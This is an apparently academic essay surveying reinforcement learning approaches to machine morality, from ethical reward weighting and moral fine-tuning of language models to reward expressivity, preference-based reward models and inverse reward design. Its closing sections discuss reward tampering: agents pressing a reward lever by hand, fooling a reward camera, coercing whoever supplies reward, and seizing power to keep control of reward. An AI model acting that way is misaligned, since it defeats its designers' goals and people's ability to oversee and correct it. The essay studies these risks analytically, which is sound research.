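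They say that their method makes it "in the best interest of the agent" to behave ethically. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) describes the method the same way and applies it to a conversational agent that learns to ask survey questions respectfully. This description makes the ethical reward sound like a bribe, which the designer offers to an agent that wants reward in return for ethical conduct.

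But the same mathematics could describe an agent with two concerns, getting to work and keeping the street clean and safe, with the second weighted 7.1 times as heavily per unit. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come close to this description when they write that the environment makes the agent "naturally inclined to behave ethically". A person who uses a bin only to avoid a fine differs from one who cares about the street, but we could write the same formula for both.

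We can also describe the egalitarian proposer as caring about both its own share and equality, or as caring only about reward and being penalized β for each unit it keeps beyond the other player's share. When β is 0.75, its reward on either description is 2.5 for keeping all ten units and 5 for an even split.

The designer divides the reward into individual and ethical parts, but the learner receives only their sum. Suppose a cleaning company builds a robot and gives it a reward of 20 for arriving at its depot, −1 for each step before that, 7.1 for each piece of litter it bins and −7.1 for each accident. The company has never thought about ethics and calls all of this the robot's individual objective. If the robot starts out the same as the civic agent and has the same experiences, training will change it in exactly the same way. The robot will therefore come to value whatever the civic agent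 does, so calling part of the reward ethical can't affect what an agent comes to value.

The choice of reward still matters. A different reward will often produce different behaviour, and an other-regarding reward can favour a concern for others where an egocentric one would not. But the agent might use the bin because it expects reward, because it wants the street to be clean, or out of habit. The reason depends on what training has produced inside the agent, so we have to study the agent to find out.

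### From an artificial conscience to moral fine-tuning

An agent can also get its moral evaluations from a separate model. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tried this with 25 text adventure games, where a player types commands such as "open the door" and reads what happens. Skilled annotators spent six months labelling acts such as theft, murder and kindness in more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code.

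The games' scores were a poor guide to morality. One game gives points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another gives none for helping an old man. In instructions that human experts wrote for getting the highest possible score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labeled immoral. An action got this label if it was bad in some respect, even if there could be a good enough reason for it.

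Hendrycks and colleagues used these labels only to evaluate their agents. To guide the agents' behaviour, they used a language model that had learned from another set of examples to recognise immoral acts, and combined its judgements with the agent's estimates of how many points each action would bring. They called this an elementary artificial conscience. It reduced immoral behaviour, and the agents remained about as successful at the games.

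This was an early demonstration that a language model's moral knowledge could guide another system's actions. But the agent itself still estimated only points, so it would have had no reason to avoid theft without the second model. The combined system could avoid harm even though the part that learned from reward had no concern about it.

Since then, researchers have increasingly used language models as the agents. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a language model with moral rewards, which means they gave an already trained model further training. The model was Gemma2-2b-it, a small one with about two billion parameters.

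The model played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, either against tit for tat or against a copy of itself that was also learning. Each prompt contained the payoffs, the previous moves, and the question of which action would earn the most points. To stop the model from relying on what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers left the game unnamed and called the moves "action1" and "action2" instead of "cooperate" and "defect". They rewarded some models with their own points and others with the total points of both players. A third group received only a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and a fourth received its own points with the same penalty. All models received −6 for any answer other than the two permitted actions.

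After 1,000 rounds of updates, models rewarded only with their own points defected nearly every time against tit for tat. Those with the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate, even though they were still prompted to get the highest score. Those with only the deontological penalty almost never defected against a cooperator. During training they also came to prefer cooperating in general, which their reward had not encouraged. Models with both their own points and the penalty cooperated about half the time, but also learned not to defect against a cooperator.

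The researchers also tried to reverse selfish training. They rewarded some models for their own points during the first half of training, then switched to a moral reward for the second half. These models became more cooperative, though less so during training than models given a moral reward from the start. In tests afterwards, the two groups played similarly. A selfish strategy in a model this small is therefore not permanent, but we can't tell from this whether the model lost a selfish aim or only a habit of choosing "action2".

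### Did the language models learn the moral principle?

A model that had learned to care about the total payoff should stop cooperating in a game where cooperating lowers the total. Tennant and colleagues tested this by giving the models four new games and renaming the actions "action3" and "action4". In one game, the players get 4 each if both choose the action labelled as defecting, 1 each if both choose the one labelled as cooperating, and nothing if their choices don't match.

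The models played against an opponent that chose at random, so cooperating produced an average total of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and defecting produced 0.5 × 8 = 4. The models with the utilitarian reward still cooperated nearly every time. They had learned to choose the action that maximised the total in the training game, rather than to maximise the total in any game.

The deontological models seemed to do better. In all five games, they mostly defected after the other player had defected and almost never after it had cooperated. But in this game, if both players have just cooperated, the rule forbids defecting, even though defecting could earn them 4 each. So although the rule carried over well, that isn't evidence that the models were concerned about the other player.

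Further tests suggest that the models may not have learned even a rule about cooperation. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original action names, so that "action2" meant cooperating, the selfish models looked very moral and the others looked worse. The selfish models had learned to choose "action2" and kept choosing it. Something similar happened when the researchers reversed the order of both the rows and the columns in the payoff table.

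This also weakens the evidence from the new games, at least for the utilitarian models. In those games, "action3" always meant cooperating and "action4" always meant defecting, so a model that had learned to choose the lower number would have seemed to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for prompts that mentioned a game but gave no payoffs, where the models' choices resembled their choices in training.

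In another prompt, "action3" was to clean the house with a flatmate and "action4" was to wait for the flatmate to clean it alone. The models' choices were closer to random, although models with a utilitarian or deontological reward still leaned towards helping and those with a selfish reward towards waiting. This could be the beginning of a more general disposition, or again a preference for the first of two labels. A larger model might learn to connect the reward with the flatmate's interests, but the reward function would be the same whether or not it did.

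## Can a reward signal serve as a moral standard?

Most of Tennant and colleagues' language models failed to learn the principle behind their reward. But even a model that had learned the utilitarian principle perfectly, and always chose whatever gave the two players the largest total payoff, would choose rightly only if the largest total is the right aim. The researchers had already decided that it was when they wrote the reward function. A reward can fail as a moral standard because it can't express what morality requires, or because it expresses a mistaken requirement.

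### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the bolder claim that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. That claim concerns what an agent will become able to do, so the older hypothesis matters more for whether reward can serve as a moral standard. If the hypothesis is true and treating people fairly is a goal, then some reward function captures that goal.

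Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis by imagining that Alice wants Bob, a learning agent, to do a task and can convey it only through rewards. They considered Markov rewards, the usual kind, which depend on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, but on nothing earlier. They proved that there are tasks that no such reward can convey, such as to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

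Another of their examples has a structure that matters for fairness. Suppose a care robot has one biscuit to give out in the morning and one in the afternoon. Alice wants Ann and Ben to get one each and doesn't mind who goes first. The robot knows only what time of day it is. Let its reward be a for giving Ann the morning biscuit, b for giving it to Ben, c for giving Ann the afternoon biscuit and d for giving that one to Ben:

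| Morning | Afternoon | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | a + d |
| Ben | Ann | b + c |
| Ann | Ann | a + c |
| Ben | Ben | b + d |

The totals for the two fair policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unfair ones. The fair policies therefore can't both score higher than both unfair ones, whatever numbers Alice picks. If she makes the two fair policies tie for the highest total, the unfair ones must have that total too.

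Alice can solve the problem by letting the robot remember who had the morning biscuit. "Afternoon, Ann has eaten" and "afternoon, Ben has eaten" then count as different situations, and she can reward the robot for giving the afternoon biscuit to whoever has not eaten. The problem therefore comes from what the reward depends on, not from its being a number. It is still a serious problem for morality, because promises, debts and compensation all depend on what happened earlier. Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents needed running totals of everyone's rewards for a similar reason.

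Fair lotteries cause a related difficulty. If there is only one biscuit, Alice may want the robot to toss a coin. But *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and the same reasoning applies to the coin toss. A random choice can earn the most reward only if every act it might select would earn just as much, so the robot could give Ann the biscuit every day without losing any reward. Alice would have to make tossing the coin a separate action and reward that.

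These cases aren't rare. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments, they nearly always found some that no reward could express. They also devised an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. However, Alice needs to know which environment Bob will be in, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. This is awkward if we want a moral standard to apply generally.

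By contrast, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the hypothesis is true if the goal is one chosen action for every situation. Alice can give +1 for that action and −1 for any other. Reward can therefore express a complete code of conduct, provided the situations include everything relevant. But Alice has to answer every moral question before she can write this reward, so the reward only encodes a standard she already has.

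### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to capture it. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories. Given some assumptions about how to interpret the hypothesis, a suitable reward exists exactly when the ranking meets five conditions. Some moral views seem to violate four of them:

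| Condition | What it requires | A view that seems to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Some gains in happiness and in justice are incomparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Few people reject this |
| Independence | Mixing two outcomes with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | Tossing a coin for a biscuit is better than just picking someone |
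| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No treat is worth any risk of killing someone |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event can weaken a preference about what follows, but can't reverse it | Whoever missed out in the morning should come first in the afternoon |

The first condition has received the most attention in discussions of ethics. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward function can't encode a goal on which happiness and justice are incomparable. Incomparability is different from a tie. Suppose a council can either build a park or compensate people it once wrongly evicted. If the two options were equally valuable, adding a bench to the park would make the park the better option. Many people would think the bench doesn't settle the choice, even though they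 ranked neither option above the other. A reward function can't represent this view, because increasing one of two equal numbers always makes it the larger.

The council's need to choose is a good reason to build a machine with a ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

Continuity rules out giving one value absolute priority over another. A designer can imitate absolute priority by giving the ethical reward a large enough weight, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did, but how large depends on what else is at stake. In their litter example, the weight had to exceed 7. If the policy that merely avoids hitting anyone brought an individual return of 2.86, twice what it did, the agent would use the bin only if

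0.59 + 0.24w > 2.86 + 0.12w

which requires a weight of about 19. An agent built with their weight of 7.1 would stop using the bin. It would have seemed to put ethics first only because nobody had offered it enough.

### More than one number

A natural response is to give the agent several rewards. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligent agents, like animals, must balance conflicting objectives, and that a designer should represent these as a vector, a list of separate numbers. They accept that a weighted sum can combine the objectives into one reward, but point out that no weighted sum will select certain compromises.

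Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 units of welfare and Ben none, a second does the reverse, and a third gives them 4 each. If Ann's welfare has weight w and Ben's has 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the third policy never scores highest, whatever the weights. Yet someone who gives priority to the worse-off person would choose it.

For a single decision, Alice could use the lower of the two numbers as the reward, but this fails over a series of decisions. If Ann gets 10 on Monday and Ben gets 10 on Tuesday, the lower number is 0 on both days, although they end up with 10 each. An agent that tracks the two totals separately can detect that the outcome is equal. It can also change its behaviour quickly if its designers change their priorities, because it has kept learning about both objectives.

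Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that vectors of rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Bowling and colleagues note that using vectors means giving up at least one of their five conditions. Someone also has to decide how to choose between a policy that is better for Ann and one that is better for Ben. The designer of a single reward makes that decision when setting the numbers. Using a vector makes the decision easier to see and change, but it still needs a moral justification from somewhere else.

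### The reasons behind a number

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what moral concept a reward could represent. They argue that it can't represent rightness, because rewards come in degrees and philosophers treat right and wrong, unlike good and bad, as all-or-nothing. An act may still count as right because it belongs to the best policy. They think a reward comes closest to representing how good an act is in one respect. But most acts are good in several respects and bad in others, and a single reward can represent only one of these.

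They borrow an example from Peter Singer. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you come across a drowning child. You should save the child, but the promise still matters, which is why you should apologise to your friend. Suppose that saving a life adds 100 to the reward and breaking a promise subtracts 2, for a total of 98. Some other act might earn 98 without breaking a promise. The rewards are equal, but you owe an apology only in the first case, and nobody could work out from the reward alone whether you owe one.

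A reward number also doesn't show why a reason counts. The child's danger is a reason to save her, perhaps because her death would be a bad outcome or because ignoring her would fail to respect her dignity. Both theories recommend a rescue, so designers who held different ones could write the same reward for this case. But those designers might disagree about whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people.

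Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish doing the right thing from responding in a fitting way. Suppose two people donate the same amount to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Only the first responds in a fitting way, but a reward for donating would reinforce both.

They recommend a separate reward function for morality, so that we can at least tell moral goodness from what serves the agent's task. They are more favourable to vectors, whose entries could stand for different reasons. However, they criticise a later version of Rodriguez-Soto's method because it ranks values in a fixed order. A child's welfare matters more than a promise to have dinner, but it doesn't follow that every small gain in welfare matters more than every promise.

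### Cake or Death

Knoks and Slavkovik apply this analysis to a toy problem called "Cake or Death", which David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman published in 2016 to show how reinforcement learning could handle ethical uncertainty. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns a reward of 1 if cake is ethical, and killing earns 3 if death is ethical. The agent can act immediately or first ask a companion which act is ethical.

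Suppose that both possibilities are equally likely, the wrong act earns nothing and asking is free. The expected rewards are then:

- bake immediately: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- kill immediately: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- ask, then do what the answer favours: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

The best policy is to ask, which the 2016 paper took as evidence that a learning agent can find the sensible course.

Knoks and Slavkovik credit the problem with including a "true" ethical reward function, which makes it meaningful to call the agent's behaviour moral or immoral. But by that standard, killing three people is right if the companion answers "death". They add that the agent asks because asking maximises expected reward, so it is incidental that its policy is also moral.

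The first objection may be slightly unfair. An agent that is uncertain about ethics has to consider some false moral views, and some of these may be horrible. Knoks and Slavkovik allow that the death case might represent only a possibility the agent can't rule out, or might just be a joke. The deeper problem is that the agent can discover which reward function applies, but not that a function which rewards killing is a bad guide to ethics. It can't question the sizes of the rewards either. Killing immediately has a higher expected reward than baking immediately only because someone set the reward for killing at 3 and the reward for baking at 1.

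### Teaching reasons instead of numbers

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents a prototype agent that learns reasons for acting. Its task is to deliver a package across a narrow bridge, where people may be standing in the way or may have fallen into the water. The agent stores these reasons as rules, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off". It also learns which rule takes priority when it can't follow both.

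A moral judge, which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, corrects the agent case by case. If the agent walks past someone who is drowning, the judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue them, and the agent adds this as a rule. Reinforcement learning still teaches the agent how to deliver packages and how to reach a swimmer. A separate safety mechanism can block moves that would push someone off a bridge.

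Dargasz reports that in early tests the agent could learn rules from this feedback and act on them, though the tests also revealed limitations. When someone asks why it abandoned its delivery, the agent can cite the person in the water, which is a more useful answer than an agent that has learned only a number could give. An observer can also check whether the rule about rescues changed the agent's course.

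An agent's reasons can be clear and still be bad. Dargasz suggests that an agent which pushes one person off the bridge to rescue another could arguably be reasoning soundly, if it has learned that rescuing takes priority. Many people would call that wrong, just as they would call it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. The rules make this disagreement easy to find but don't resolve it, and the agent learned its priorities from the judge. Dargasz also discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A rule about rescues doesn't by itself determine whether the agent should attempt one that will almost certainly fail.

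### Voting between moral theories

A designer who isn't sure which moral theory is correct might let several of them influence the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give each theory a credence, the probability the designer assigns to that theory being correct. The simplest method multiplies each theory's score for an act by that theory's credence and adds up the results.

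Take the trolley problem with five people on the main track and one on the side track. In their experiments, a utilitarian theory scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −5, one point for each person hit. A deontological theory, which here counts only harms that the agent causes, scores them at −1 and 0. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the totals are:

Divert: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1

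Do nothing: 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5

The agent diverts the trolley. But the deontological theory gives no reason to count causing a death as −1 instead of −10. At −10, diverting would score −5.5 and the agent would do nothing. Comparing the two theories' scores would require a common scale, and perhaps there isn't one.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore have the theories vote, with each theory's influence depending on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. In one system, each theory gets a budget of votes to use over an episode. When there was only one decision to make, each theory put all its votes on the act it ranked highest, so the theory with the higher credence won even if the decision mattered very little under that theory. The system also ignored compromises that would have been acceptable under both theories.

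Their other system, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by how widely they are spread. It can find compromises, but it is flawed because an option that neither theory would ever choose can still change what the agent does. This happened when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, which the utilitarian theory scores at −300 and the deontological theory at −10.

We can see why in a simplified version of their case, with one decision, five people on the main track and a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. Without doomsday, the standard deviation of the scores is 2 for the utilitarian theory and 0.5 for the deontological one. The utilitarian vote for diverting is 0.6 × 4/2 = 1.2, and the deontological vote against is 0.4 × 1/0.5 = 0.8, so the agent diverts. With doomsday, the standard deviations rise to about 140 and 4.5. The votes fall to 0.6 × 4/140 ≈ 0.02 for diverting and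 0.4 × 1/4.5 ≈ 0.09 against, so the agent lets five people die. Dividing by the standard deviation now shrinks the utilitarian vote far more than the deontological one, even though doomsday was never going to happen.

The authors think a flaw of this kind may be unavoidable, because a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no deterministic voting system can have every property we would want. Moral uncertainty still improves on a single reward in one way, because the agent no longer treats one theory as certain. But the theories and the credences come from the designer, or perhaps from a survey. An agent that splits its credence between two false theories can follow the method perfectly and still act wrongly.

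### Fitting a reward to people's preferences

Developers of language models often avoid choosing a moral theory by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a reward model to predict these preferences and use its scores as the reward for the language model. The usual formula comes from a statistical method for ranking things by pairwise comparison, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

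P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5. The higher A scores relative to B, the closer the probability gets to 1.

Suppose 100 people read two answers to a question about how a proposer and a responder should divide ten units. Answer A recommends an even split, B recommends giving everything to the responder, and 90 people prefer A. The reward model might begin with equal scores. Each judgement for A widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − P, the amount by which the prediction fell short, and each judgement for B narrows it in proportion to P. These pressures balance when

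90 × (1 − P) = 10 × P

which gives P = 0.9. The gap between the scores is then the natural logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2. Real reward models are neural networks that learn from many different comparisons, so they can also score answers that nobody has rated.

Now suppose that the responder produced all ten units by its own work, but the question didn't mention this. The even split is unfair, yet the reward model has made no error, because it was trained to predict what people would choose and 90% of them chose the even split. Asking another 10,000 people would only measure that percentage more precisely. The reward model measures approval. Approval can be good evidence of what is fair if the people giving it know the facts and think carefully, but the formula has no term for whether they did.

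The scores also don't measure whether an answer is acceptable. Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction the same. If both answers recommend theft, one will still get the higher score. A 90% preference for A might mean that everyone leans towards A, or that one person in ten seriously objects to it.

Knoks and Slavkovik object that the standard approach to making agents moral in effect lets people train them, without asking whether the training process is appropriate or the information people provide is suitable. Those questions would remain even if a language model learned exactly what its reward model scores highly, and whether or not it came to pursue approval for its own sake.

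### Could an agent judge its own reward mistaken?

The can-collecting robot can mispredict its reward. If it expects two cans and finds one, temporal-difference learning will correct the estimate. But it has no way to conclude that it should not have received a reward of 2 for finding two cans. To reach that conclusion, an agent needs to represent something that the reward is supposed to track but might not.

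"Inverse Reward Design", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes that an agent treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer presumably chose a function that produced good behaviour in the environments they had in mind, so the agent infers which goals would have led them to choose it. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target across grass and dirt, but forgets that there might be lava. The robot treats the reward function as unreliable evidence about lava and can plan a cautious route around the lava.

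The same method could help the can-collecting robot when it meets the man with a sack of cans. Suppose that the designers wanted either every can or only discarded ones, and that the robot considers these equally likely to begin with. If the test office contained only discarded cans, the designers would have written "1 per can" in either case, so the reward function doesn't favour one goal over the other. If taking an owned can is worth 1 on the first goal and −5 on the second, its expected worth is

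0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2

and the robot should leave the sack alone, or ask. A robot that took the reward function literally would expect 1 and take the can.

If the test office had been full of people with sacks, the same reward function would support a different conclusion about what the designers wanted. Designers who wanted only discarded cans would probably have noticed the thefts and changed the function. If designers were nine times as likely to leave it at "1 per can" when they wanted every can as when they wanted only discarded ones, the probability that they wanted every can rises to 0.9. The expected value of taking a can becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so the robot takes it.

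An agent of this kind can judge its reward function mistaken only in the sense that it fails to capture what its designers wanted. If they did want the robot to steal cans, better evidence would make it more confident that it should. It can also identify the right goal only if that goal is among those it considers. Designers could have the robot consider that their own wishes might be wrong, but it would then need evidence about right and wrong beyond those wishes.

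### Learning from fallible approval

Defenders of reward learning can reply that people are in the same position. Children learn much of their morality from the approval of parents and teachers, who are often wrong, and some children later reject what they learned. Railton thinks that general learning can lead people to moral judgements beyond the norms of their community. If fallible approval doesn't stop people from acquiring a moral standard, it need not stop a machine from acquiring one.

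This reply is right about where a standard can begin, but the correction needs explaining. Suppose a girl's parents praise her for excluding a boy from another village. To discover that they are wrong, she needs some evidence besides their praise. She may see that the boy is hurt, or remember that they called it cruel when someone excluded her. She also has to understand their praise as a judgement about how to treat people, which his distress could count against. If she thinks "good" just means whatever her parents praise, his distress can't show her that they are wrong.

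The other evidence can be fallible, as long as it doesn't share all the same errors. Suppose her parents judge correctly in 80% of cases, and so does she when she relies on her own sympathy. If the errors are independent, both judgments are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right 0.64/0.68 of the time, or about 94%. If she instead asks an uncle who learned his views from her parents, his agreement adds nothing. For the same reason, collecting more ratings from people who share a prejudice won't remove it from a reward model.

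In some cases like this, the girl may only have replaced her parents' approval with that of her friends, or with the discomfort she feels at the boy's distress. This explanation would be less plausible if she kept her view when her friends disagreed, gave it up when she learned that the boy had wanted to be left alone, and applied it to children she disliked. Her sympathy may itself depend on inborn rewards. That would explain where some of her evidence comes from, but it wouldn't show that the evidence is worthless.

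She also has to be able to act on her conclusions, which is the ability that current methods for training agents do least to provide. Dargasz's agent can learn a new reason from its judge, but the framework has no step in which the agent disputes the judge's correction. Ecoffet and Lehman fix their agent's credences in advance, and describe letting an agent revise its own credences from experience as an ambitious direction for research. A language model has an advantage here, because it has learned from many moral arguments and can describe a reason to think a rater was wrong. But if the rater's choice sets the reward, training will still push the model towards that choice unless its developers let such objections change the reward.

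## Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

A language model trained on raters' choices won't necessarily want reward or the raters' approval. Researchers disagree about whether advanced agents will tend to pursue reward itself, and part of the disagreement is about what a reward does to the learner.

### How a reward changes a policy

The can-collecting robot learned by correcting a table of estimates. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which change the policy directly. The basic update is:

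θ ← θ + η × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ (theta) is the set of adjustable numbers that make up the policy; a large language model has billions of them. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. G is the return that followed the action, and η (eta) is the learning rate. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that the update reinforces each action in proportion to its return.

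Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has a single adjustable number θ and can offer either five units or one. It offers five with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. The gradient for offering five is then also 0.5. If η is 0.1 and the proposer offers five and keeps five, θ changes by

0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25

and the probability of offering five rises to 0.56. A reward of 10 would have raised it to 0.62. If the proposer offers one and the responder vetoes it, the reward is 0 and nothing changes.

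This policy's only input is a signal that it's time to make an offer. The training program does the multiplying, so the policy doesn't need to receive the 5 or represent it. The designers could keep the scores on another computer and apply the updates overnight, and the proposer would learn the same thing.

In a more sophisticated agent, though, an update strengthens whatever made the rewarded action more likely, and this could include a thought about reward.

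### Turner's argument

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks getting reward will rarely become an agent's main motive. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward.

He starts from a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see her friends. Few of these are about reward. If she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger too, and repeated often enough, this could turn her into someone who pursues reward. (Turner later corrected one detail. Policy-gradient methods make certain actions more likely in certain situations, which isn't always the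 same as strengthening the computations that came before.)

Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". In a hypothetical case, someone presses a button to update a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot learns to care about rubbish and later works out what the button does. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but caring about rubbish gives it no reason to want that. If it understands its own training, it even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it might make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

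Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not want reward, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes and they didn't end up wanting that above all else. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

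Another objection is that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement learner is guaranteed to find the policy that earns the most reward, which would include seizing the button if that earned the most. Turner answers that the same guarantee would imply that people would cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. The guarantee requires the learner to explore every option, and an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

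I think the weakest part of Turner's case is his comparison of reward with wallpaper. He answers the question of why an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training by asking why one trained in a blue room wouldn't come to care about blue walls. But an agent trained in many rooms will see walls of many colours, while reward accompanies success in all of them. Turner allows that a broad range of tasks could strengthen thinking about reward, since every task would contribute to it, whereas only mazes would strengthen a skill such as solving mazes. He expects agents to acquire some weaker desires concerning reward. He also suspects that most people, if they could have only the pizza or the pleasure of eating it, would choose the pleasure.

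Language models create a further difficulty because they learn about reward, graders and tests from text before they receive their first reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from such a model. Given a programming task, the model can infer that a program will check its answer, then reason about what that program is likely to test. If this reasoning helps, the update will strengthen it. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimiser.

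### Agents that plan by predicted reward

In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes a dispute over how much of reinforcement learning this leaves out. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that reward is the target of a broad range of its algorithms. The clearest case is a model-based agent that represents reward and uses it to choose, by predicting the results of different courses of action, scoring those results with a reward function, and taking the course with the highest score.

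However, agents trained on the same reward can represent different things as rewarding. Suppose each can that falls into a robot's bin presses a lever, and the lever sends the reward. One robot plans by predicting how many cans it will collect and counting 1 for each. Another plans by predicting how often the lever will go down. Both robots collect cans at first. Then they notice that they could press the lever by hand a hundred times in the time it takes to find one can. The first robot expects 0 from pressing the lever by hand, so it keeps collecting cans, while the second expects 100 and starts pressing.

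Both robots choose actions by predicted reward, but only the second has a reason to interfere with the lever. Designers can build the first by writing "1 per can" into the planner and giving it a reliable way to predict how many cans it will collect. If the robot learns from experience what brings reward, it could become either one, because every can it collected also pressed the lever.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that sufficiently capable agents could give themselves high reward "by fiat". For example, an agent playing a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts the score. If a person supplies the reward, the agent would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. An agent that found an easy way to get high reward would also have little inclination to stop.

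### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent trained on reward would probably want reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the set-up using a hypothetical magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world.

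The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. It might be the number on the box, or it might be the number that the camera sees. While nobody blocks the camera, these are always the same, so no amount of ordinary experience favours one over the other. Suppose that the box shows 0.6, that honest work could raise this to 0.7, and that the agent considers both explanations equally likely. It could also hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward depends on the box, the agent will still get 0.6, and if it depends on the camera, it will get 1:

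0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8

The agent expects more reward from using the paper than from improving the world. Once it tries the paper, it receives a reward of 1 and has no reason to go back.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. An advanced agent will form hypotheses about how its environment works, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person could.
2. It will understand the costs and benefits of finding out more, and will probably act rationally on that understanding.
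3. It won't start with a strong bias towards thinking that its goal is what the reward reports on, and not the reward itself.
4. Testing which of these is its goal will cost it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough actions available can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

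The last two assumptions are about what an agent could do. They fail for a program that can only move chess pieces. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* makes the same point about restricted agents in general, but notes that internet access would open up many more actions. If all six assumptions hold, the consequences could be severe, because an agent that controls its reward will also want to stop anyone from taking that control away. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes this as an incentive to gain arbitrary power. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which presents the 2022 argument for general readers, concludes that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

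Critics have mostly attacked the first assumption, or what Cohen infers from it. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot can understand where its updates come from and still want only a clean street. Cohen replies that the argument applies to any agent that refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success, whatever its deeper motive for pursuing reward.

This reply is correct about agents that treat reward as information about what to pursue, like the idealised agent the 2022 paper analyses. But the robot doesn't treat reward this way, because training has made it care about rubbish and it has no uncertainty about its goal that the next reward could resolve. So the two sides disagree about which kind of agent training will produce, and Cohen's six assumptions describe what happens if it produces the first kind.

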